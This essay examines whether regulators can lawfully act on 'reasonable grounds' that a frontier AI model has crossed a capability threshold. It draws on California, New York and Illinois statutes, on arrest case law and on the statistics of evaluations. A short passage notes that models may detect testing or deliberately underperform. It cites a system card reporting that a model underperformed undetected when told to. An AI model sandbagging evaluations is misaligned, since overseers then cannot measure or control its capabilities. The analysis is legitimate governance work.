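# Can regulators decide on reasonable grounds that a frontier AI model has crossed a capability threshold?

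## Capability thresholds and who holds the evidence

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model triggers a legal duty, a restriction or a company safeguard. The European Union and several American states now attach duties to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each law needs a way to identify which models it covers and which are dangerous. The developer trains and tests the model and keeps the records, and a regulator usually sees only a fraction of this evidence. The legal question is whether the regulator may act on "reasonable grounds", a standard below proof, or must wait until it knows more.

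Suppose a safety tester at a large AI company writes to California's attorney general about a newly trained model. The company has not released the model, but staff already use it for their own work. The tester reports that in an internal test, the model broke into a simulated corporate network, from the first probe to the theft of data, with no human help. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), prohibits the company from retaliating against an employee for such a letter if the employee works on these risks and has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

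The attorney general now has one letter. The model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that turn inputs into outputs), test logs and training records are all on the company's servers. SB 53 requires the company to publish a transparency report on the model, but only by the time it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The company must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers deaths and injuries, catastrophes that have happened, and models that deceive their developer outside a test of deception, so a worrying test result does not qualify. The state may also have the company's own summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets, but the summary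 will not cover this model if the company has not yet assessed it.

### Three kinds of threshold

The facts the attorney general would have to show depend on how the law defines its threshold. Legislators have based thresholds on a measured input, an ability or a risk, and SB 53 uses all three.

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25. To show that a model crossed either threshold, a regulator needs a count of those operations. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, Bullock and colleagues (2024) see relying on compute as an advantage because people can measure, monitor and verify it, and developers can estimate it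 before training starts, so they know early whether the law will cover a model.

Verification is easy, though, only for someone who has the records and knows what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing that produced synthetic training data, or a run that failed and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also report an industry estimate that post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text, takes 10 to 20 percent of the training total. If initial training took 8.8 × 10^25 operations, a 10 percent share for post-training brings the total to about 9.8 × 10^25, below California's threshold, and a 20 percent share brings it to 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it does not mention synthetic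 data or failed runs. The act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, the first time by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Bullock and colleagues describe it as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, together with a far smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the governor vetoed the same month. Such models also do better with more computing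 time per answer, which a count of training operations does not include. And as computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models exceed any fixed threshold. In the tester's case, a count of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would show that SB 53 applies but give almost no evidence about the network attack.

A capability threshold is defined by a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a network attack unaided. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 partly used this approach. Its main definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included models with high performance at tasks such as automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and models that could easily be modified to reach that performance. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. After objections that the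 bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with a condition that training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. Each large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

Someone has to test a model to show that it has crossed a capability threshold. A capability evaluation tests whether, and how reliably, a model can do a given kind of task. The result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. One tester might give a model good tools and many attempts and see it succeed, while another with poorer tools sees it fail. Both would be reporting honestly, but an outsider who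 sees only the failing score cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test was weak.

A risk threshold is even harder to apply. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

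A test can show that the model is able to break into a network, but not who will get to use the model, whether the safeguards will hold, which networks somebody would attack or how much damage would follow. A regulator has to forecast these things, which partly means predicting what people will do. SB 53 also excludes information that the public can already find in similar form elsewhere, so the regulator has to estimate what the model adds. A very capable model may pose little risk if it is tightly guarded. Conversely, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that attacks on a widely used model could do dramatic harm even if the model has no innate capacity to cause a catastrophe.

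### Who knows what

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Two other states have since passed similar laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) was signed on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its framework and audit duties start a year after the act takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois subsection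 on transparency reports has no separate starting date, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which predates the signature, gives 2028 for those reports too.

All three acts use the 10^26 compute threshold, the $500 million revenue test for large developers and the same definition of catastrophic risk, so their duties fit into one table.

| Evidence | What the developer alone holds | What it must publish or report | What outsiders can observe |
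|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Logs of every run, including failed ones | Transparency reports need not give the figure | Company statements; rough estimates from hardware and spending |
| The company's own ability thresholds | The reasoning and internal debate behind them | Large developers publish a framework: California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 | The published framework |
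| Tests before release | Full logs, prompts and tools; the model itself | No transparency report until deployment | Leaks and whistleblowers' accounts |
| Tests at release | The same, plus results left out of the summary | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Outsiders' own tests of the public version |
| Internal use | Usage and monitoring records | Large developers send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | Almost nothing |
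| Critical safety incidents | System logs and internal investigations | California: 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois: 72 hours from a reasonable belief. All three: 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Visible harm; yearly state reports without names, from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois |
| Compliance with the framework | Internal records | Illinois: a yearly independent audit from 2028. California and New York: no audit | The redacted Illinois audit report |

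Most of what reaches the state or the public is a summary that the developer writes. Moses (2026) makes this complaint in a forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, and adds that California's two newer audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not require any developer to undergo an audit. New York's wording on frameworks is a little stricter than California's, but the developer still writes the description. Under the codified section in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them.

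Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 itself does not entitle the state to read it. The acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that tested its model weakly and honestly reported the low score could at least argue that it had not broken this rule.

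The Illinois audit gives an outsider more access than any other duty in the table. The auditor may see all materials that the job reasonably requires, including unredacted versions, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted report. But the audit covers compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised in its framework without judging whether the model can break into a network.

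New York and Illinois use a standard below proof, but they apply it to the developer. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York's act does not give the state a similar power to act on a reasonable belief that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It does allow a new office in the Department of Financial Services to add reporting requirements by rule, which the office could use to obtain more than summaries.

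Congress could still change these duties. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. Its original version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since proposed allowing state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

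### Four decisions a regulator may take

After receiving the tester's letter, the attorney general might want to do any of four things. The first is to ask for more information, by demanding the logs, questioning the company or requesting a new test. The second is to classify the model, which means formally deciding that it belongs to a legal category, so that the duties of that category apply. The third is to restrict the model, by ordering the company to withhold it from release or stop using it internally. The fourth is to punish the company for something it has already done or failed to do.

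SB 53 provides for punishment and very little else on this list. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, leaves an incident unreported or departs from its own framework. New York sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither act contains a procedure for deciding that a particular model has a dangerous ability; models are classified by a compute threshold, without any official decision. (In the EU, a model can be classified by a decision called designation.) New York forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. California may go further. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI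 Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for legislation that include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

Some mistakes in these decisions do more harm than others. A groundless request for information takes up staff time and exposes some confidential material, but a groundless restriction can hold back a product for months. Regulators get the evidence for the more serious decisions by asking for it, so if they had to prove that a model had crossed the threshold before they could ask, they would seldom be able to gather that evidence.

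In law, the standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a fact before a decision-maker may act on it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of that standard. The standard of review is how closely a court checks a regulator's decision, and it applies only if the company challenges that decision.

SB 53's whistleblower rules illustrate both the standard and the burden of proof. Suppose the company dismisses the tester, who sues. The tester must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the letter contributed to the dismissal. The burden then passes to the company, which must show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate reasons. To get a temporary court order in the meantime, the tester needs to show only "reasonable cause" to believe that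 a violation has occurred, which is the lightest standard in the section and applies to the order that a court can most easily undo.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Some of the trouble comes from deciding whether the law applies by looking at the model. Ball, who wrote before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan propose looking at the company instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can measure spending, and the set of companies at the frontier changes far more slowly than the models do.

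Their argument against ability triggers bears most on evidence. If a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, a developer that looks for the ability and finds it takes on new duties that it could have avoided by not looking. They call these incentives "quite perverse", since the public depends on large developers to discover what their systems can do. Dangerous properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to establish and perhaps not yet determinate. A trigger based on spending applies regardless of what the developer finds.

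Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it has discovered major new capabilities in any system it is training, storing or deploying, and what tests it used. This would also close the gap in the tester's case, because nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model or wait for a release. The attorney general could compare the tester's letter with the company's latest statement and ask about any difference.

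Companies might split their spending among several legal entities to stay under a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, fairly convincingly, that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer to proliferation. If cheap models behind the frontier acquire dangerous abilities, a spending threshold will not cover their developers.

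The three state laws already combine a compute threshold, a revenue test and duties that mostly concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this general kind of mixture as a possible intermediate step. However, revenue and spending tests cover different firms. A richly funded laboratory with nothing on sale would meet a $1 billion spending trigger, but under SB 53 it would not count as a large developer and would not have to give the state summaries of risk from internal use.

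A trigger based on the company determines who has to answer questions, but not what a particular model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that detecting new capabilities and measuring the associated risks would still be difficult. That may be tolerable for disclosure duties, which apply whatever the model can do, but a restriction on one model requires a finding about that model. The incentive not to look would then return in a milder form, because a developer that the law covers anyway still has reason to prefer a gentle test if a bad result could keep its product off the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow, in a note, that a trigger for systems that "clearly" exhibit highly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if legislators draft it with caution. California's attorney general would then have to rely on one letter and whatever the company chose to add to establish that the model's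 ability was clear.

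## What reasonable grounds means in law

If a statute requires only "reasonable grounds", a single letter can be enough to act on. Courts have interpreted that phrase mostly in cases about the police, who often have to decide whether to arrest or search someone long before they can prove a crime. A court interpreting the phrase in an AI law would probably start from these cases, although the analogy has limits because a company under investigation is in a different position from a person being arrested or searched.

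### What the official thinks and what the official knows

To have reasonable grounds, an official must actually hold the suspicion or belief, and the facts the official knows at the time must justify it to a reasonable observer.

The classic account of suspicion comes from the Privy Council's *Shaaban v Chong Fook Kam* (1969), an appeal from Malaysia that English courts cite as *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam*. The police had arrested two men over a death from reckless driving but soon released them for lack of evidence, and the men sued for false imprisonment. Lord Devlin summed up suspicion as "I suspect but I cannot prove". Suspicion arises near the start of an investigation, which ends when the police have prima facie proof, meaning enough admissible evidence to go to trial. Suspicion can also rest on material that is inadmissible in court. Lord Devlin thought it desirable for the police to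 complete their case before arresting anyone, but he warned that a ban on earlier arrests could seriously hamper them.

The two parts appear most clearly in the House of Lords' decision in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996). A constable in Northern Ireland arrested a man under an anti-terrorism act after a superior officer ordered the arrest and told him at a briefing that the man had taken part in a murder. Everyone accepted that the constable did suspect the man. The dispute was over whether he had reasonable grounds, which the police had to prove. The trial judge called their evidence about the briefing scanty, but he inferred that the briefing had contained enough detail to provide reasonable grounds, and the Lords let his finding stand. It helped the police that the man's barrister had chosen not to cross-examine the constable about the briefing.

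The police also argued, unsuccessfully, that a superior's order is sufficient by itself. According to Magrath's (1996) summary of the decision in *Law Report*, the constable must receive some basis for the order, such as an informer's report. Only what the constable knows counts, so the arrest is unlawful if he has no good grounds himself, even if a colleague has ample grounds.

In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Raissi* (2008), the Court of Appeal applied this rule to an arrest made ten days after the attacks of September 2001. The judges described the threshold for reasonable suspicion as low, but they agreed with the trial judge that an officer cannot support his suspicion by arguing that his superior probably had other information.

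A regulator could easily face the same problem if, for example, an intelligence agency told California's attorney general that it had secret evidence about the model but refused to describe it. By analogy with these cases, the assurance alone would not give the attorney general reasonable grounds, but a short account of what the agency learned, and how, might. The analogy is imperfect because the power of arrest belongs to the individual constable, while a regulatory power usually belongs to an office, so a court might look at what the office as a whole knew. Even then, somebody in the office would need to have the grounds before it acted.

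Some statutes drop the subjective part. In *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* (2018), prosecutors had charged two people with sending money abroad when they knew or had "reasonable cause to suspect" that it might fund terrorism. The UK Supreme Court rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution had to prove actual suspicion, largely because Parliament had deliberately changed the earlier wording, "knowing or suspecting", in 1989. Under the new wording, the prosecution has to show that a reasonable person with the defendant's information would have suspected that the money might fund terrorism, not just that such a person might have suspected it.

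This version suits duties to report, because people cannot escape the duty by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. Under the same British act, people in regulated businesses commit an offence if they stay silent when they have reasonable grounds for suspecting that someone has committed certain terrorist funding offences, even if they do not suspect it themselves. The "reasonable belief" that starts the reporting period for AI incidents in New York and Illinois looks similar.

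### From suspicion to proof

Canadian courts separate suspicion from belief more clearly than most, and in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Chehil* (2013) the evidence progressed from grounds for suspicion to grounds for belief. In November 2005, two police officers read the passenger list of an overnight flight from Vancouver to Halifax. Mandeep Chehil was travelling alone on a one-way ticket, had been one of the last passengers to buy a ticket, had paid cash and had checked one bag. The officers associated this pattern with drug couriers, so they lined up his bag with nine other pieces of luggage and brought in a sniffer dog. On its second pass, the dog sat down in front of Chehil's bag, and then in front of a cooler next to it. The police arrested Chehil and found three kilograms of cocaine in his bag and no drugs in the cooler.

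The court held that the passenger list gave the police reasonable grounds to suspect Chehil, which means that a crime was a reasonable possibility. That justified having the dog, Boris, sniff the bag from outside. To arrest Chehil, the police needed reasonable grounds to believe, which requires a reasonable probability. Boris's reaction met this higher standard because the earlier facts were strong, the dog was reliable and there was no innocent explanation.

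Canadian appeal courts put reasonable grounds to believe below the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. An official may therefore have reasonable grounds to believe something that a civil court would not yet find proved. This makes "probability" a slightly misleading word in the court's older phrase for the threshold for belief, "credibly-based probability", where the emphasis is on "credibly".

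| Standard | What the evidence must show | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch or generalised suspicion | Nothing specific to this person or thing | No use of the powers discussed here |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Objective, specific facts that make it a real possibility | Canada: a dog sniff or a brief investigative detention. UK: an arrest |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Credible, objective information that makes it reasonably probable | Canada: an arrest and a search of the luggage |
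| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely than not | Judgment in an ordinary civil claim |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | A criminal conviction |

Arrest appears in two rows because British police can arrest on suspicion, while Canadian police generally need belief. Legislators and courts choose the standard for each power. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, the choice depends on how far the power intrudes on a person's privacy and how important its purpose is. By the same reasoning, an AI law could let a regulator demand test logs on suspicion but require belief before the regulator withdraws a model from use.

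The choice between "believe" and "suspect" can decide a case. Law360's *Appeal court decision compares ‘believe’ and ‘suspect’* describes a Canadian appeal in which the judge found that the trial judge had applied the wrong legal test. The trial judge had written "reasonable grounds to believe" throughout.

### Why there are no percentages

The Supreme Court of Canada treats suspicion as a lower standard than belief but doesn't assign a percentage to either. It describes the assessment of suspicion as flexible, fact-based, and grounded in common sense and everyday experience, and it requires judges to consider all the circumstances together. The trial judge in Chehil's case erred by examining the cash, the late booking and the other facts one at a time and finding an innocent explanation for most of them.

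Estimating the probability is also difficult in practice, because nobody knows what fraction of passengers who travel alone, pay cash at the last minute and check one bag are carrying cocaine. The officer would have to base any figure on an impression, and the figure would look more exact than the impression.

A fixed percentage would also ignore how specifically the evidence points to a suspect, which matters to the courts. If the police knew that one in five passengers on a flight was carrying drugs, but had no information about any particular passenger, the chance for each would be 20 percent. The police would still have only a generalised suspicion, which the Canadian court does not accept. In an English case, the police arrested six people who operated CCTV equipment, after somebody appeared to have tampered with the tapes. Only one of them could have committed the offence, so the average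 chance for each was about 17 percent, but the evidence pointed to a small group with access to the tapes. The Court of Appeal accepted that case as an illustration of how low the threshold for reasonable suspicion is.

Without numbers, judges disagree about whether the standard has been met. Blue Line's *Top court split on whether police had sufficient grounds* reports a case in which a driver slowed sharply from 112 km/h in a 110 km/h zone, parked by the roadside before the police reached him and apologised for speeding. The Canadian judges split over whether the police had enough to use a sniffer dog. Skolnik (2016), in *The Suspicious Distinction between Reasonable Suspicion and Reasonable Grounds to Believe*, argues that the distinction between possibility and probability may not even be useful. He has a point, because almost anything is possible, and a possibility is only a probability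 that nobody has estimated. The best reply is probably that the word "possibility" matters much less than the requirement of objective facts about the particular person, which a court can check afterwards.

### A finding about the evidence

Suppose the attorney general reads the tester's letter on Monday, questions the tester and concludes that there are reasonable grounds to believe that the model can break into a network unaided. On Friday the company hands over logs showing that an engineer had given the model a working password, and that the model fails without one. The model is below the threshold, but Monday's finding was still correct, because it was about the evidence available that day, and that evidence supported it.

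A regulator can have reasonable grounds to believe that a model has crossed the threshold even if it has not. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary*, Lord Hope said that the court examines the grounds in the officer's mind and judges them as they stood when he used the power. The information may turn out to be wrong, and the police do not have to prove that it was true. The Supreme Court of Canada accepts that the police will sometimes reasonably suspect innocent people, because suspicion concerns possibilities.

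The principle also works against officials, because facts that police learn after a search do not count towards the suspicion they needed beforehand. The cocaine in Chehil's bag therefore could not justify the search that found it. Similarly, a regulator that restricted a model on a hunch would still have lacked reasonable grounds, even if tests a month later showed that the model could do everything the regulator had feared.

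A company that produces a reassuring test result after the decision has therefore not shown that the regulator was wrong to act, though it may well have shown that the regulator should now stop. Lord Diplock, whom the House of Lords quoted with approval, described the English law of arrest as a compromise. The police may arrest on reasonable cause, but they must bring the suspect before a court as soon as practicable. The low standard is tolerable partly because the police can hold the suspect on that basis only briefly. An AI law that let a regulator restrict a model indefinitely on reasonable grounds would adopt the low standard without the limit on how long it can be relied on.

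The distinction also matters to drafters, because a statute can make a power depend either on reasonable grounds or on the fact itself. British customs statutes have not always made clear which they meant. *Tort—False imprisonment—Arrest without warrant of an ‘offender’* (1942), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, concerns a customs act of 1876 that allowed the arrest of an "offender". The court held that the word included a person whom officers reasonably suspected of the offence. An act of 1979 raised a similar problem by letting customs officers detain any thing "liable to forfeiture". The question in a case reported by ICLR, a publisher of law reports, was whether officers could detain goods because they reasonably suspected that nobody had paid the duty, or only if the duty was in fact unpaid. Under the stricter reading, even officers who acted on excellent evidence would have had no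 power under that section if the importer later proved that the duty had been paid.

If a law allowed a regulator to restrict "a model that has" a dangerous ability, the developer could make the same argument and would be well placed to win it, because it has all the logs. Canada's Parliament has avoided this problem in some regulatory statutes by writing the lower standard into the text. The Supreme Court of Canada's examples include customs searches, as well as searches of people and the opening of mail under the act on money laundering and terrorist financing.

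### Four hard examples

The attorney general's evidence could be weaker than a signed letter from a tester. In each case below, the question is whether a model can carry out a network attack unaided, and the regulator has only one piece of evidence. The answers apply the police cases by analogy, so a court could reasonably disagree on the closer ones.

An anonymous tip from someone who claims to work for the developer may support reasonable suspicion, depending on its source and context. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary*, Lord Steyn noted that a tip-off from a member of the public may be enough, and Lord Hope expressly included anonymous information. The statement "Their new model is terrifying" supports neither suspicion nor belief. A message that names the internal test, gives its date, describes each stage of the attack and uses the company's code name for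 the model supports suspicion, because an outsider would struggle to invent details that the regulator can partly check. It would seldom support belief, because the regulator cannot tell whether the writer saw the test, heard about it second-hand or has a grudge.

Independent confirmation could turn the tip from grounds for suspicion into grounds for belief. O'Hara later took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, and *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001) found no violation of his right to liberty as regards the reasonableness of the suspicion. It emerged then that the scanty briefing had been backed by four informants who had all proved reliable before, according to the text of the judgment on lagen.nu, a legal database. They gave the police the same names in separate meetings, and none of them knew that the others existed. Four employees who had all read the same message in an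 office chat would be much weaker evidence, because they would all be relying on one source. If the tip got a checkable detail wrong, such as by giving a date for a test that never took place, there might no longer be grounds even for suspicion.

A leaked spreadsheet might show that the model completed 90 percent of a benchmark of hacking exercises. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers score different models. The regulator has to ask whether the spreadsheet is genuine, whether it refers to this model and whether the exercises resemble the ability in the statute. If the answers are plausibly yes, the score supports suspicion. A high score in general programming would not support it, since plenty of harmless models are good at programming. The Supreme Court of Canada has made the same point about travellers, saying that characteristics shared by many innocent people are insufficient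 grounds for suspicion.

To get from suspicion to belief, the regulator needs to know how reliable the test is. The court likewise considered both Boris's results in controlled tests and his record in the field to be relevant, and it told trial judges to scrutinise this evidence in the absence of legislated standards. By analogy, an authenticated score on a test that had rarely given false alarms could support belief. Evidence that the answers had been in the model's training data would weaken that support, because the model might have memorised them. A leaked low score also deserves attention, because officials may not ignore information that points to innocence. Police officers have no duty, however, to look for more of it before they act on suspicion.

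A rival's allegation carries less weight because the rival gains if the regulator delays a competing product, but that is not a reason to dismiss it. An officer must consider all the available information and may disregard only what there is good reason to think unreliable. A competitor's bare assertion supports neither suspicion nor belief, and a second competitor repeating it would add almost nothing. If the rival tested the public version of the model and supplied its prompts, tools and full results, that would normally support suspicion, because someone else could repeat the work. If the regulator or an independent laboratory repeated the work and got the same result, there would be good grounds for belief, and the rival's motive would hardly matter.

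The trend forecast is the most difficult of the four. Suppose each new generation of models has been better at network attacks than the last, and a simple extrapolation puts the next generation over the threshold. This looks like what the Canadian court calls generalised suspicion, which attaches to an activity or a place instead of a specific person. The forecast would apply equally to every company at the frontier, including one that had removed the relevant material from its training data. A police profile of drug couriers has the same weakness. Officers may consider the characteristics in the profile, but they still need objective facts about the person in front of them. On this view, a trend alone supports neither suspicion nor belief. A forecast about models that do not exist yet is also poor evidence that an existing model has crossed a threshold.

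A serious objection to that answer is that a careful forecast might be right more often than an anonymous tip, so it seems odd to let a regulator act on the tip but not the forecast. The rule against generalised suspicion protects people from indiscriminate searches. An AI model has no privacy to invade, and although its developer has trade secrets and a business to protect, only a few companies are at the frontier. Legislators could reasonably decide that a trend justifies routine questions to all of them. They would do better to write that power into the statute directly, as a duty on every developer, than to stretch the meaning of suspicion to cover it.

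A more specific forecast would also change the answer. If this developer's previous model had failed only the last step of the attack, and the company had since trained a larger model on records of successful attacks, the forecast would rest on facts about the new model and could well support suspicion. Belief would still require a test result, or something close to one.

The Supreme Court of Canada allows facts that prove little separately to support suspicion when taken together, even if they also have an innocent explanation. An anonymous tip describing a successful attack, a leaked score from the same week and a predecessor that nearly crossed the threshold would together make a far stronger case than any one of them, perhaps strong enough to support belief. The regulator would first need to check that the tip and the score did not come from the same person.

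## What tests and outside evidence can show about a capability

One well-documented success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the prompts, tools and computing budget that the testers provided. The tester's letter to California's attorney general describes a success, so if accurate, it is strong evidence that the model has the ability. A company that wants to reassure the attorney general will usually have to rely on the model's failures, which are weaker evidence.

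A success can mislead too. In the earlier example, an engineer had given the model a working password, which made the break-in much less alarming. The model might also have memorised the solution from its training data or exploited a mistake in the test. A success is well documented only if an outsider can see the logs, find out what help the model had and rule out these explanations. Failures in other tests, however many, don't cancel a well-documented success, just as a runner who has once finished a mile in under four minutes is capable of it no matter how many slower miles she has run.

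A failed test has more possible explanations than a passed one. The testers may have elicited the capability poorly, or the model may have refused to help with something that looked like a crime. Models may also notice that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected.

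### Results that rule a capability in or out

A low score can support a firm conclusion if the test suits the purpose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report their tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Among other things, developers would state which scores "rule in" a dangerous capability, giving high confidence that it is present at a concerning level, and which scores "rule out" the capability, giving high confidence that it is not.

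Their example is a multiple-choice test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, on which novices with an undergraduate science degree score 60 percent. Answering such questions is probably much easier than guiding someone through real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60 percent therefore almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, but a higher score doesn't establish that a model has it, so the developer needs to test further.

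A test that is easier than the dangerous task can help rule a capability out, because a model that fails the easier version is unlikely to manage the harder one. By the same reasoning, a test that rules a capability in has to be at least as hard as the dangerous task, which makes it much more difficult to build. Many tests are too hard to rule the capability out and too easy to rule it in, so their results are only suggestive.

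McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether they chose these score ranges before or after running the test. A company that has already seen the score can set the danger level just above it.

Suppose the company tells the attorney general only that the model failed all ten of its attempts at the network attack. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend their standard from biology to hacking. Under an extended version, the company would also have to describe the kind of attack it was worried about, give a sample task, and explain how it graded the attempts. It would name the exact version of the model, list the safeguards active during the test, and describe the prompts and tools. It would report average or best results with a measure of uncertainty, and compare them with what human experts achieve. It would also state what result would have changed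 its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anybody disagreed.

The meaning of a low score can depend on which model version was tested and which safeguards were in place. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some developers report results only for models with safeguards. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be if users found a way around them.

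Some of these details could help an attacker. The standard lets a developer leave them out of the public report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can meet all 28 criteria with a badly designed test, as long as it discloses enough for readers to spot the flaws. A complete report lets a regulator work out how much weight to give a model's failure on a test, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

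### Ten attempts at a network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run a test very close to the one in the letter. In its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished.

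Those three successes in 10 attempts show that Claude Mythos Preview can complete the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the exact 95 percent interval, which is the range of success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

If a model fails all ten attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is the rate p at which ten straight failures would have only a 2.5 percent chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.31. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

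| Successes | Attempts | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 3 | 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% to 4% |
| 0 | 370 | 0% to 1% |

The company's ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds almost one time in three. An attacker who can try again does not need a reliable model. Even at a success rate of 7 percent, the bottom of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about half the time. Testers would need about 370 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1 percent. That would be slow and expensive, since AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

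Whether a test result meets a threshold depends on the threshold's wording. If a law covers models that "can" carry out such an attack, one success is enough. If it covers models that succeed more often than not, 3 successes in 10 attempts don't settle the question, because the confidence interval includes 50 percent. If the law doesn't mention reliability, the regulator and the company may disagree about which standard applies.

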